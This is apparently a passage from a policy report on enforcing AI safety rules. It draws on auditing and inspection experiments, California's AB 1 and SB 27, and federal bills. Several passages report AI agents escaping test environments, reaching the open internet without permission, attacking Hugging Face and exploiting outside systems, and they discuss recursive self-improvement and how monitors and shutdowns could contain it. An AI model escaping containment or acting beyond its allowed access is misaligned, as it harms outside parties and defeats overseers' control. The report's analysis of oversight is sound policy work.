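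As Chopra points out, Zuckerberg certifies that the company has followed the required procedures and that he is not aware of any material noncompliance. This certification is weak because an executive can meet the second condition by not asking about noncompliance. Chief executives also certify their companies' financial accounts under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but accountants have agreed-upon standards for them, and there is no equivalent standard for a safe AI model.

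An AI law could avoid this problem by asking for specific facts. A chief executive could certify, for example, that the company had tested every model its staff used internally, or had reported every case in which an agent reached the open internet without permission. The executive would then need somebody to check these facts before signing. Personal penalties might also make staff more reluctant to put bad news in writing, so such penalties work best when a regulator can see the original test results.

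### Restricting the product

Some recent cases against Meta have required it to change its products as well as pay. After a New Mexico judge ruled in August 2026 in a separate case about children's safety, Meta's total bill in that case came to $942 million. That was less than six days' profit, and Fortune (2026) reported that the shares fell by less than half a percent. But the judge also ordered an overhaul of protections for children on Facebook and Instagram, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice. Later that month, Meta settled with nearly all the other states for $18 billion and accepted limits on when children can use its services. The limits include daily caps, a ban on night-time use and forced pauses (Viviani, 2026).

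A restriction like this is harder to treat as a price because the company can't pay and carry on as before. A suspension that ends only when the company fixes the problem is even harder to budget for, because nobody knows how long it will last. If a model brought in $2 billion a month, a three-month suspension would cost as much as the EU's maximum fine on Meta.

Suspending a popular model would also hurt the hospitals, businesses and others that depend on it, so a regulator might hesitate to do it, just as it might hesitate to take a television station off the air. Holding back the next model causes less disruption because nobody relies on it yet. The FTC's 2023 proposal to block Meta's new products and the cap on Boeing's production both followed this logic. An order to hold back an AI model would also have to cover the developer's internal use of it.

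### Deleting the model

The FTC has sometimes ordered companies to destroy what they built by breaking the law. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage app company that had used some of its users' photographs to develop facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete the resulting models and algorithms, as well as some of the data. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete images and the facial recognition models built from them, and to stop using the technology for security in its stores for five years.

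Deletion takes away the gain from a violation without anyone having to estimate it, which would have avoided much of the argument over Facebook's $5 billion fine. It suits violations committed while making a model, such as training on stolen data or skipping a test the law requires before training continues. It makes less sense as a punishment for a late incident report.

These were small models, and no comparable order has destroyed a leading general-purpose one. A judge who reduced a $219 billion penalty to $25 billion would probably hesitate to erase a model that cost billions to train and is used by millions of people. Deletion could also leave the developer with much of the benefit if it had already used the model to write software or produce training data for a successor. The regulator would also need access to the company's systems to confirm that no copies remained.

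## Field experiments on inspections, auditors and publicity

Facebook's second privacy assessor found gaps that PricewaterhouseCoopers had not reported, but much else had also changed, so one company's history can't show that the stricter rules were the reason. Economists have found better evidence by comparing large groups of similar firms that regulators treated differently more or less by chance. Four of their studies, two from India and two from the United States, test the effects of private auditors, extra inspections and bad publicity.

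### Auditors who work for the polluter

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more heavily polluting plants to have an environmental audit every year. The plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures the pollution and sends the results to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. The High Court of Gujarat created this system in 1996 with sensible safeguards. Audit teams need a new certificate every two years, a firm can audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who files inaccurate reports can lose its certificate.

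Hardly anybody trusted the audits. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits, put 233 of them at random under new rules for two years, and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

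- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of from the plant. This was enough to pay for honest work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. Auditors knew about the re-checks but not when or where they would happen.
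- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The engineers also re-checked some plants under the old rules and found that the ordinary audits were badly inaccurate. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

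The new rules reduced these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, so the result is not explained by better pay attracting better auditors. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant that had not hired it. These auditors already knew how to measure pollution, and they reported it more honestly when they could no longer lose a customer by doing so.

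### Whether honest audits made plants cleaner

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution. But the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily have been chance.

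Pollution fell without much gain in compliance because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. They were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly. When the regulator's own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, officials threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in under 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for readings more than ten times the limit. Moderately dirty plants therefore had little reason to cut pollution, even when their auditors were honest.

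The result therefore depended on the regulator as well as the auditors. In the year before the experiment, officials had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. An AI office that received equally honest reports but could not punish anyone could not put the same pressure on the worst offenders.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began receiving a bonus for accuracy in the second year, which suggests that the bonus helped, but that evidence comes from timing and not from random assignment. The re-checks were probably essential, because without them an auditor could have taken the higher fee and skipped the measurements.

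The evidence on pollution is also weaker than the evidence on honesty. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the gap, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings shrinks the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Each year, around 30% of plants submitted no audit, and the new rules did not clearly change that. Two years may also have been too short for auditors and re-checkers to start colluding. Still, the researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water.

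### Twice as many inspections

If missing information was the problem, more visits from the state's own inspectors should also have helped. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested this at 960 plants in Gujarat, including those in the audit experiment. The regulator doubled the inspection rate for half of the plants, chosen at random rather than by the inspectors, who normally decide which plants to visit.

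Compliance rose only slightly. In one comparison in the *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018), average pollution at plants due for extra inspections was less than 0.02 standard deviations lower, which is indistinguishable from no change.

The researchers' explanation is that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When inspectors chose which plants to visit, half the plants got fewer than one inspection a year, while those they expected to be dirtiest could get ten. Random visits found fewer extreme violators, which were the plants the regulator punished. Officials took no further action in about 83% of the rounds in which they could have. They didn't know which inspections belonged to the experiment, so they were not singling out the extra ones to ignore.

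This fits the formula for when a firm complies, because doubling the probability of inspection gives a plant little more reason to comply if its likely fine is close to zero.

One case in the supplement shows how inspection and punishment can have different effects. Inspectors visited a plant in September 2008, and the records show no response. In January 2009 the regulator ordered the plant to close, and it installed new equipment 16 days later. After further inspections, the regulator ordered it to close again in May, and it changed its production process within eight days. The researchers chose this case to illustrate their method, so it may not be typical.

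Some plants also received a letter reminding them of their legal limits, but it had no significant effect on pollution. The letters went out shortly before the final measurements, so plants had little time to install equipment. Still, the result is not encouraging for an office whose main tool is advice.

The study partly supports letting inspectors use their judgment. Reformers often want to replace judgment with fixed or random schedules, since an official who chooses whom to visit can also choose to spare a friend. In a simulation based on the experiment, inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, though that figure depends on the researchers' model of how plants and officials respond to each other. The researchers also found that the regulator knew little about how much individual plants polluted, so its choices could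 have been much better.

Judgment can go badly wrong when it relies on bad information, as it did with the undeserved good rating at Davis-Besse. A regulator could guard against this by sending most inspectors where it suspects trouble and a few to randomly chosen places, to find problems it has been missing.

### Random inspections that did work

Random inspections in California achieved much more. From 1996 to 2006, the state's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces.

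Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress under the same title, reported that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% a year and the cost of injuries by 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years. Inspected firms were no more likely to close, and the study found no detectable loss of jobs or sales, although the sales estimate is imprecise and consistent with anything from a fall of 8% to a rise of nearly 9%.

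The researchers counted injuries from insurance claims because employers' own logs can be misleading. An inspection often makes a firm keep better records, so its recorded injuries may rise even as the workplace gets safer. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled after the federal safety agency fined a few of them for poor record-keeping. Similarly, if an AI office does its job well, developers may report more incidents in its first years, and critics may blame the office for a problem it has only uncovered.

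The main weakness is the comparison group. Cal/OSHA chose the inspected firms at random, but the researchers didn't have the full list from which it chose, so they found comparable firms by matching on industry, region and number of employees. Some of those firms may have been on the agency's list but escaped a visit because inspectors had some discretion. The Department of Labor therefore classed the study as nonexperimental in its review and rated its causal evidence "moderate". The two groups had similar injury trends beforehand, which makes it more believable that the inspections caused the difference. All the firms had a single site, so the results may not apply to large companies.

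It is unclear why random inspections worked in California but barely worked in Gujarat. Levine suggests that firms may have fixed the violations inspectors found, learned something from the inspector, or become more attentive to safety, but the study can't separate these explanations. Another likely reason is that employers already pay for many injuries through insurance and lost work. The firms in the study had average workers' compensation costs of about $25,000 a year, so a 26% reduction saved roughly $6,600 annually. An inspector who points out a dangerous machine may therefore save the owner money, whereas cleaning a plant's wastewater mostly benefits people downstream.

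AI companies face both kinds of risk. An expert visit may be enough for flaws that threaten a developer's own customers, like the security holes in ChatGPT Agent. But a developer would suffer only a small part of the harm from an engineered pandemic, so the Gujarat plants are probably the better guide for dangers like that.

### Press releases as a penalty

A regulator can also punish a firm by publicizing its violations. In 2009 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing a press release whenever a workplace's violations led to a fine of at least $40,000. It sent the releases to local media and industry publications, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*.

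The $40,000 rule accidentally created a useful experiment. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first got a press release. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this cutoff to measure how publicity affected other workplaces. Those workplaces complied substantially better and had fewer injuries after a release. The trade publication ProSales, in *Study: OSHA Violation Press Releases Increase Compliance*, puts the improvement in compliance at 73%. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to get the same improvement as from one release.

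Johnson's evidence suggests that employers improved safety mainly to avoid costly reactions from their own workers, who can organize, demand higher pay for dangerous work or leave. The effect therefore depends on workers hearing the news and being able to act on it. The American Economic Association notes that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers may reduce the effect, though workers now also use social media to publicize bad practices.

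Every release described violations that OSHA had already found and fined, so the figure of 210 does not mean that a press officer can replace 210 inspections. Other employers also learned from the releases that OSHA was imposing large fines nearby, so some may have feared a fine more than embarrassment. Because the method compares cases close to the cutoff, it provides less evidence about very small or very large violations.

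Publicity is nonetheless a very cheap addition to enforcement. An AI office could use it without the power to fine, provided it can establish the facts and has permission to publish them.

### How AI companies choose their evaluators

Outside organizations already test frontier models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses in their safeguards. The developer usually chooses the evaluator, much as a plant in Gujarat chose its auditor, and decides what the evaluator may examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a small field in which evaluators depend on companies' goodwill, examine narrow questions and report their results unevenly.

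Developers' own policies leave them plenty of freedom. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 10% for having outsiders check its testing methods. The framework mentions working with external experts and lets an internal safety group request extra evidence, including from independent evaluators, but it doesn't set up regular outside checks.

An evaluator can also lose access partway through a review. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes settling access rights before the review begins, which would make it harder for a developer to restrict access later or block questions about a worrying result. But the agreed terms can also include restrictions from the start. For example, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack agreed in advance not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

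Governments mostly haven't required independent checks on AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions on evaluation and verification. Ninety provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party; some allow either. Requirements for independence tend to come from older rules on banking and data protection. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, tells financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. A bank's AI supplier may therefore face a stricter independent check than the developer of the model the supplier uses.

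None of this shows that AI evaluators falsify results, and there are reasons to expect them to be more honest than Gujarat's auditors. Several are non-profits whose influence depends on their reputation for honesty. METR has published a risk report without needing developers' approval, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. But even an honest evaluator can produce a reassuring report if the developer requests only the tests it is confident of passing.

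The field has begun to write its own rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a standard called AEF-1, which requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company, and says that payment should not depend on results. The payment rule still leaves evaluators with a reason to please a developer that might hire them again. If an evaluator earns a fixed $500,000 for each review and expects five more from the same developer, a harsh report wouldn't reduce its current fee, but it could lose $2.5 million in future work. In Gujarat, the plant could no longer threaten to withhold future work because somebody else chose the auditor.

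*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends public registers of conflicts, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and limits on what else auditors can sell their clients. These would help, particularly since many AI experts own shares in the companies they would be auditing. But Gujarat already had limits on repeat work and the threat of decertification before the experiment, and 29% of readings still falsely showed compliance. Rules on auditors' conduct did much less than changing who hired the auditors and checking their work.

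Outsiders often can't tell how independent an evaluation was. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) judged the independence of twelve evaluation projects from visible signs because the contract terms were secret. A government could improve this quickly by making developers publish who paid for each evaluation, who set its scope, and whether the developer could delay or edit the report. Readers could then discount a report that the developer had controlled, although the conflict of interest would remain.

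### What would work for AI

A government could copy Gujarat's hiring arrangement fairly directly. It could charge developers a levy, use the money to pay evaluators, and assign them itself, as California's bills for state-appointed evaluators would partly do. Random assignment would be harder because there are so few qualified AI evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and most of them could do the same job, whereas an AI evaluator with expertise in biology can't simply replace one who specializes in hacking. Annual rotation could also waste much of what evaluators learn about a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to understand a complicated client, which would suit AI better.

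Re-checks are a bigger problem because there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is. In Gujarat, the engineers measured the same pollutants in the same places with the same equipment as the auditors, usually within a couple of weeks. Two competent evaluators can test the same AI model and honestly disagree because one gave it better tools or more time. If one evaluator spends an extra month and discovers that the model can help design a weapon, a quick re-check may miss it. The more thorough evaluator would then lose any bonus that depended on matching the re-check.

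Re-checks could still catch simpler failures. A second team can check whether the evaluator ran the tests it reported, whether it used the version of the model the company later released, and whether the logs support its conclusions. It can also repeat a specific attack to see whether a safeguard still fails. An evaluator would then find it hard to invent results, but it could still choose weak tests.

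Another way to check evaluators is to give them a problem with a known answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which the person paying for monitoring secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. An AI office could arrange for a developer to hide a known flaw in a test copy of a model, then see which evaluators report it. Evaluators might get good at finding planted flaws and remain poor at finding natural ones, but the office could at least identify evaluators who weren't looking for flaws.

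No experiment on AI developers could provide evidence as strong as that from Gujarat. With ten developers, five under each set of rules and one safety score for each, the standard error of the difference would be √(1/5 + 1/5), or about 0.63 standard deviations. That is three times the size of the effect on pollution in Gujarat, so an equally useful reform would be indistinguishable from chance variation. Catastrophes are also too rare to use as a measure. An office could count near misses, but a falling number might mean only that developers had stopped looking for them. The office will have to rely partly on evidence from other industries and on its own judgment about causes.

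There are few AI developers, so an oversight office can visit all of them, but it will find it hard to choose which of their thousands of tests, internal uses and training runs to examine. The Gujarat results support investigating suspicious signs, such as a model's unexplained internet traffic, over checking everything equally.

Publicity might work better on AI developers than on the workplaces Johnson studied. Skilled AI researchers are hard to replace and can easily find other jobs, so developers have a lot to lose if those researchers disapprove of them. An automatic publicity rule like OSHA's would also stop officials from sparing companies they would rather not embarrass. California's SB 53 does nearly the opposite by keeping incident reports confidential. But a press release in AI can warn only a handful of other developers, who may already have heard the news, and one that emphasizes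 a model's hacking ability may even attract customers. The office would do better to publicize the precaution that the company failed to take.

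## California's bills for evaluators inside companies and emergency orders

On 7 December 2026, California legislators introduced two bills that would give the state powers it does not have under SB 53. AB 1, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would put evaluators inside the largest AI companies and let officials order a company to stop training, using or releasing a model. SB 27, by State Senator Josh Becker, would limit how much of their computing power the very largest developers can use to make AI more capable.

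Neither bill is close to becoming law. The legislature starts work in earnest on 4 January 2027 (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*), and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on AI legislation that month (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). But SB 53 lost its audits and most of its maximum penalty shortly before it passed, and these bills could change just as much. SB 27 still has blanks in place of some of its most important numbers.

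### The Newsom administration's case

Governor Newsom vetoed the tougher SB 1047 in 2024. Two years later he ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) cited AI agents that had worked to defeat companies' security measures and people who had apparently tried to make biological weapons with AI products.

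The state's Government Operations Agency published the resulting report on 18 November. Four outside experts advised on it, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies legal and regulatory systems for AI, and Rob Reich, a former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute.

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes the reasoning. In dozens of recent incidents, models had escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. Developers were also using AI to build new AI, which could lead to recursive self-improvement, where a model designs its own successor without human input. If nobody can check or stop this work, the administration expects incidents to become more frequent and humans to eventually lose control over how AI develops.

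It therefore recommended that the state, rather than each company, set minimum safety standards. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting a model down. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency or cap the use of recursive self-improvement.

The escapes are good evidence for faster reporting and outside checks, but the case for a cap depends more on prediction. Although nobody has yet seen a model improve itself too quickly for officials to respond, it would be too late to start drafting a rule if that happened.

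### What AB 1 would add to SB 53

AB 1 would amend SB 53 and tighten much of it, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026).

| | SB 53 (in force) | AB 1 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing operations that make a model "frontier" | More than 10^26 | More than 10^25 |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
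| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline when lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| Risk assessment | Published summaries at release, periodic summaries for internal use | Required before internal use and before release |
| Independent checks | None required | Evaluators assigned by the state to large developers |
| Emergency orders | None | Office of Emergency Services can issue them |

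The new test for a large developer would cover well-funded startups with almost no sales, which SB 53's revenue test excludes. The bill would also widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include losses of control like those in the summer of 2026, and strengthen whistleblower protections.

In *RTFB*, a review of both bills, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that AB 1 treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. Before its engineers start using a new model, a developer would have to consider whether the model could dangerously speed up AI research. Under SB 53, a company decides for itself how to handle that risk.

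### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor whom the state assigns to work inside an AI company. Because the state makes the assignment, the bill avoids the main fault of Gujarat's old audit system, in which each plant picked its own auditor. Whether the evaluators could do their job would also depend on their pay, their access, whom they report to, and what happens when a company refuses them. In her summary of the bill, Bauer-Kahan explains who assigns the evaluators but not these other terms.

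Evaluators' pay is the easiest part to get right, because a levy to fund it would cost developers little. Suppose each developer gets two evaluators, and each evaluator costs $1 million a year, enough to compete with some industry salaries. The levy would then be 2% of the research budget of the smallest company in the "large" category, and 0.02% for a company that spends $10 billion on research.

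Access is harder to secure because developers will want to limit it. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack accepted limits on their questions. An evaluator would not have to do so if the law gave them the right to see the original test logs and monitoring alerts and to question staff.

The evaluators also need to be able to report directly to the state. If they had to raise every concern with the company first and wait for its answer, warnings could stay inside the company, as they did at Boeing.

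A weak rule would do the most damage when a company refuses to give an evaluator access. If the penalty for locking an evaluator out of a test were $1 million, a company might pay it to hide a flaw in a product worth billions. A better rule would bar the company from using the model until the evaluator had seen what they asked for. The company would then lose time by stalling, and the state would not have to prove that the hidden material was dangerous.

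### Orders to stop

Emergency orders under AB 1 could require a company to contain a critical safety incident or disclose information about one. They could also suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The orders would cover even a model that a company has never sold, while the EU's AI Office may be unable to act on such a model.

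Days after the administration released its report, Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objected that proposals like these assume somebody can recognize an approaching catastrophe. Officials need to know what evidence justifies an order and who may issue it, and companies need to have tested the shutdown procedure. AB 1 partly answers this by tying orders to critical safety incidents. But if the definition requires officials to judge how much an incident raised the risk of catastrophe, they may hesitate, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did over Davis-Besse. A plain fact, such as an agent reaching the open internet without permission, would be a safer trigger. Regular shutdown drills would address the rest of the objection.

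A developer could probably ask a court to review an order, as companies generally can when a state agency acts against them. It matters whether the order stays in force during the review. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so an order that lapsed whenever a company appealed would be useless in a similar emergency. But a mistaken order could be very expensive. Suspending a model that earns $2 billion a month would cost its developer about $67 million a day. A sensible compromise would let an order take effect at once but expire within days unless a judge extended it.

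By the same figure, if the only penalty for ignoring an order were SB 53's maximum of $1 million for a violation, the company would earn that back in about 20 minutes. To deter companies from ignoring orders, the state would need a much larger daily penalty, or a court order that executives could go to jail for disobeying.

### The summer of 2026 under AB 1

OpenAI would have counted as a large developer, so it would have had to assess its unreleased model for catastrophic risk before using it internally. But a company can't assess a model without testing it, and the agents escaped during a test. The duty would have helped only if it also covered the risks of the test, including what might happen with the model's safeguards switched off. An embedded evaluator could at least have asked who was watching the agents and how quickly those people could shut them down.

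The state might have heard about the problem in May, when OpenAI detected irregular activity. If that activity was a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report it to the state within 24 hours, about two months before the attack. California's complaint alleges 80 or more losses of control, and reports of even a few would have given officials a reason to demand changes.

The deadline for reporting the July attack would have started late if AB 1, like SB 53, counts from when the developer discovers an incident. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, so the state might not have received a report until a day after that. By then, Hugging Face had probably shut the agents out. The one-hour deadline would probably not have applied, because nobody's life seemed to be in danger.

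Afterward, an order from the Office of Emergency Services could still have suspended the model and required OpenAI to hand over its logs and a list of earlier incidents. OpenAI might have resisted, as Attorney General Rob Bonta says it did with his subpoena, but the demand would have come about two months earlier.

AB 1's emergency powers would therefore have come too late to stop the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would have had a better chance of preventing it through the earlier reports and an evaluator who noticed the weak monitoring.

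### SB 27 and the share of computing power

SB 27 is meant to slow AI development while safety work catches up. It covers developers that have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations and spent more than $1 billion, including staff pay, on frontier AI research and development in the past year. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets five companies.

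The most detailed criticism comes from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's sponsors and would like it to pass. *Analyzing SB 27* lists many ways to get around the bill.

From 1 April 2027, a covered developer could use no more than a fixed share of its computing power for frontier research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill leaves the percentage blank. Each month the developer would publish a report on how it divides its computing power, what its models can do, and how much its employees think AI speeds up their work.

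A cap on research's share of computing power doesn't limit the total used for research. Suppose the cap is 40% and a developer has 100 units of computing power, with 60 for research and 40 for customers. It could comply by cutting research to 40 units. But it could also keep research at 60 units and add 50 units of servers for customers, because 60 is 40% of 150. Roon, a pseudonymous writer on AI who likes AB 1, has doubts about SB 27 partly because it uses fractional caps, according to Mowshowitz.

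The share is also easy to manipulate. The bill counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. Many chips perform about twice as many operations per second when they work with less precise numbers. Suppose a company divides identical chips equally between research and customers but uses the less precise numbers only for customers. If it counts every operation equally, research appears to use a third of its computing power instead of half. Lifland and colleagues add that a company with several types of chip has more ways to arrange them in its favor.

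SB 27 would also make a developer wait before using a new model to automate AI research. The bill leaves the length of this wait blank as well. The wait would start when the company last changes the model's weights, and until it ends, the company may only train the model, test it, sell access to it, or run it for safety and security. The aim is to stop each model from speeding up work on the next one within weeks.

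Checking this would require records of what employees do with each model, and it could be hard to decide which uses count. For example, if an engineer asks a new model to fix a bug in the training software, it is debatable whether that materially improves the training process. A startup could also buy access to the model, use it for AI research without waiting, and share or sell the results to the developer.

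Lifland and colleagues are most worried about an exemption from both the cap and the wait for models that took fewer than 10^25 operations to train. Because training methods keep improving, a new small model may do better research than the older, larger models that a company could use after waiting several months. They recommend removing or revising the exemption. It may also let some companies avoid the cap, since only spending on larger models counts toward the $1 billion.

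From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could limit the pace of progress in other ways or require developers to use a minimum share of their computing power for safety. Focal News reports that the office would adjust the caps every quarter. Developers could relabel commercial work as safety work to meet the minimum, because much of their work serves both purposes. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

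The maximum daily penalty for each violation is $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. That percentage is also blank, and it makes a large difference. Suppose breaking the cap lets a developer with $30 billion in revenue launch a month early and gain $500 million. At $1 million a day, a single violation would have to last 500 days before the penalty matched the gain. At 0.1% of revenue, or $30 million a day, it would take 17 days. A court could also order the company to comply, but only the Attorney General can sue, and there are no criminal penalties.

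The chance of getting caught would be low at first. Independent verification of the monthly reports starts only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator cannot audit them before then, so the state would depend on companies' own figures and on whistleblowers. If AB 1 also passed, its evaluators could check the figures much sooner, provided their job covers it.

Lifland and colleagues hope the bill could delay the most dangerous developments by "quite optimistically, a year or so", but they also fear it will come too late. One of them thinks there is a 50% chance of superhuman AI researchers by May 2027, a month after the first limits would begin. Even that start date is ambitious, because a California law normally takes effect the following January unless two-thirds of each house passes it as an urgent measure. Other legislators want to go further, and KTVU's *California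 senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a Senate package, introduced the same day, that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

### Support from inside the industry

Bonta is formally co-sponsoring both bills, something his office does only a handful of times a year. Mowshowitz also lists supporters who work for developers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI backs both bills based on what he has heard about them, and his colleague Leo Gao is very excited about them. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind calls the bills urgent and hopes Google will support them.

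They speak for themselves, not their employers, so their support is weak evidence of how hard the companies will lobby. But it suggests that some people who would have to work under the rules consider them workable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at the launch of SB 27, said developers skip basic safety practices because they are "not willing to risk falling behind".

### Objections and replies

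An evaluator with an employee's access would learn trade secrets, such as training methods and launch dates, and might later work for a rival. Each extra account also gives thieves another way in. Bank examiners have long handled commercial secrets under legal duties of confidentiality, and California could add a waiting period before an evaluator joins a competitor. Secrecy is a stronger objection to SB 27's public reports, because a report that a company had suddenly moved half its computers to training would reveal that a new model was coming. To address this, the state could receive the figures monthly and publish them later.

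Another possible objection is that a disaster-response agency doesn't know enough to suspend an AI model. AB 1 has a section on a new California Frontier AI Preparedness Center, which could help if it attracts good technical staff. In September Newsom also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. These laws can help the state identify qualified people but can't quickly increase their number. Demand for them will also grow, because dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026). Still, pausing a model that has just escaped takes less expertise than certifying in advance that it is safe.

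Companies might threaten to leave California. The state has a lot to lose, since 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there, according to the executive order. But their researchers live there too, and moving would not help for long if other states passed similar rules. The Massachusetts Senate has approved a requirement for independent evaluators to test the most capable models, as Mendelsohn (2026) explains in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. The House version has no such requirement, and the proposal fails if the two chambers do not agree by 5 January. The threat to leave is more believable against SB 27, because a cap on research would burden a developer far more than hosting two evaluators. California would also find it harder to enforce an order against a company whose staff and computers were all in Texas.

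A draft federal bill would block state laws on AI model development for three years, which could make much of this irrelevant. Newsom says Congress should adopt California's framework, or at least treat it as a minimum. Mowshowitz argues that the danger is too urgent to keep waiting for a federal law. The draft has no legal force yet, but a developer that expects Congress to override California's rules has a reason to delay preparing for them.

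## Federal proposals for a safety board, an AI department and a ban

In 2026, members of Congress proposed three very different federal bodies to oversee AI developers. None of the bills had become law by early December. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

### A board in the Commerce Department

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, proposed by Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, would require companies to test new models for safety and security before releasing them. Companies would also have to share each new model with the federal government before release, according to Grube (2026) in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*. Developers can currently decline federal testing. A permanent AI Safety Board would evaluate risks and set enforceable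 standards, and violations could cost up to $250,000 per day, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*.

The board would see models early, but its effectiveness would depend heavily on what it could do about a model that failed. If it could only issue fines, the developer of a commercially successful model would earn back each day's fine within minutes.

The senators introduced the bill on 24 September and tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects. Warner told reporters that this "probably won't happen" (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*). Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected five days later (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). By 8 October the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote.

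Other senators had discussed stronger powers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would have let the government block unsafe models, overridden state AI laws and placed a duty of care on AI companies. A duty of care requires companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, whether or not a rule lists them, so it comes closer to requiring responsible conduct than a list of required tests does. But a court usually decides what was reasonable only after somebody has been hurt. The talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

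### A department, a pause and a ban

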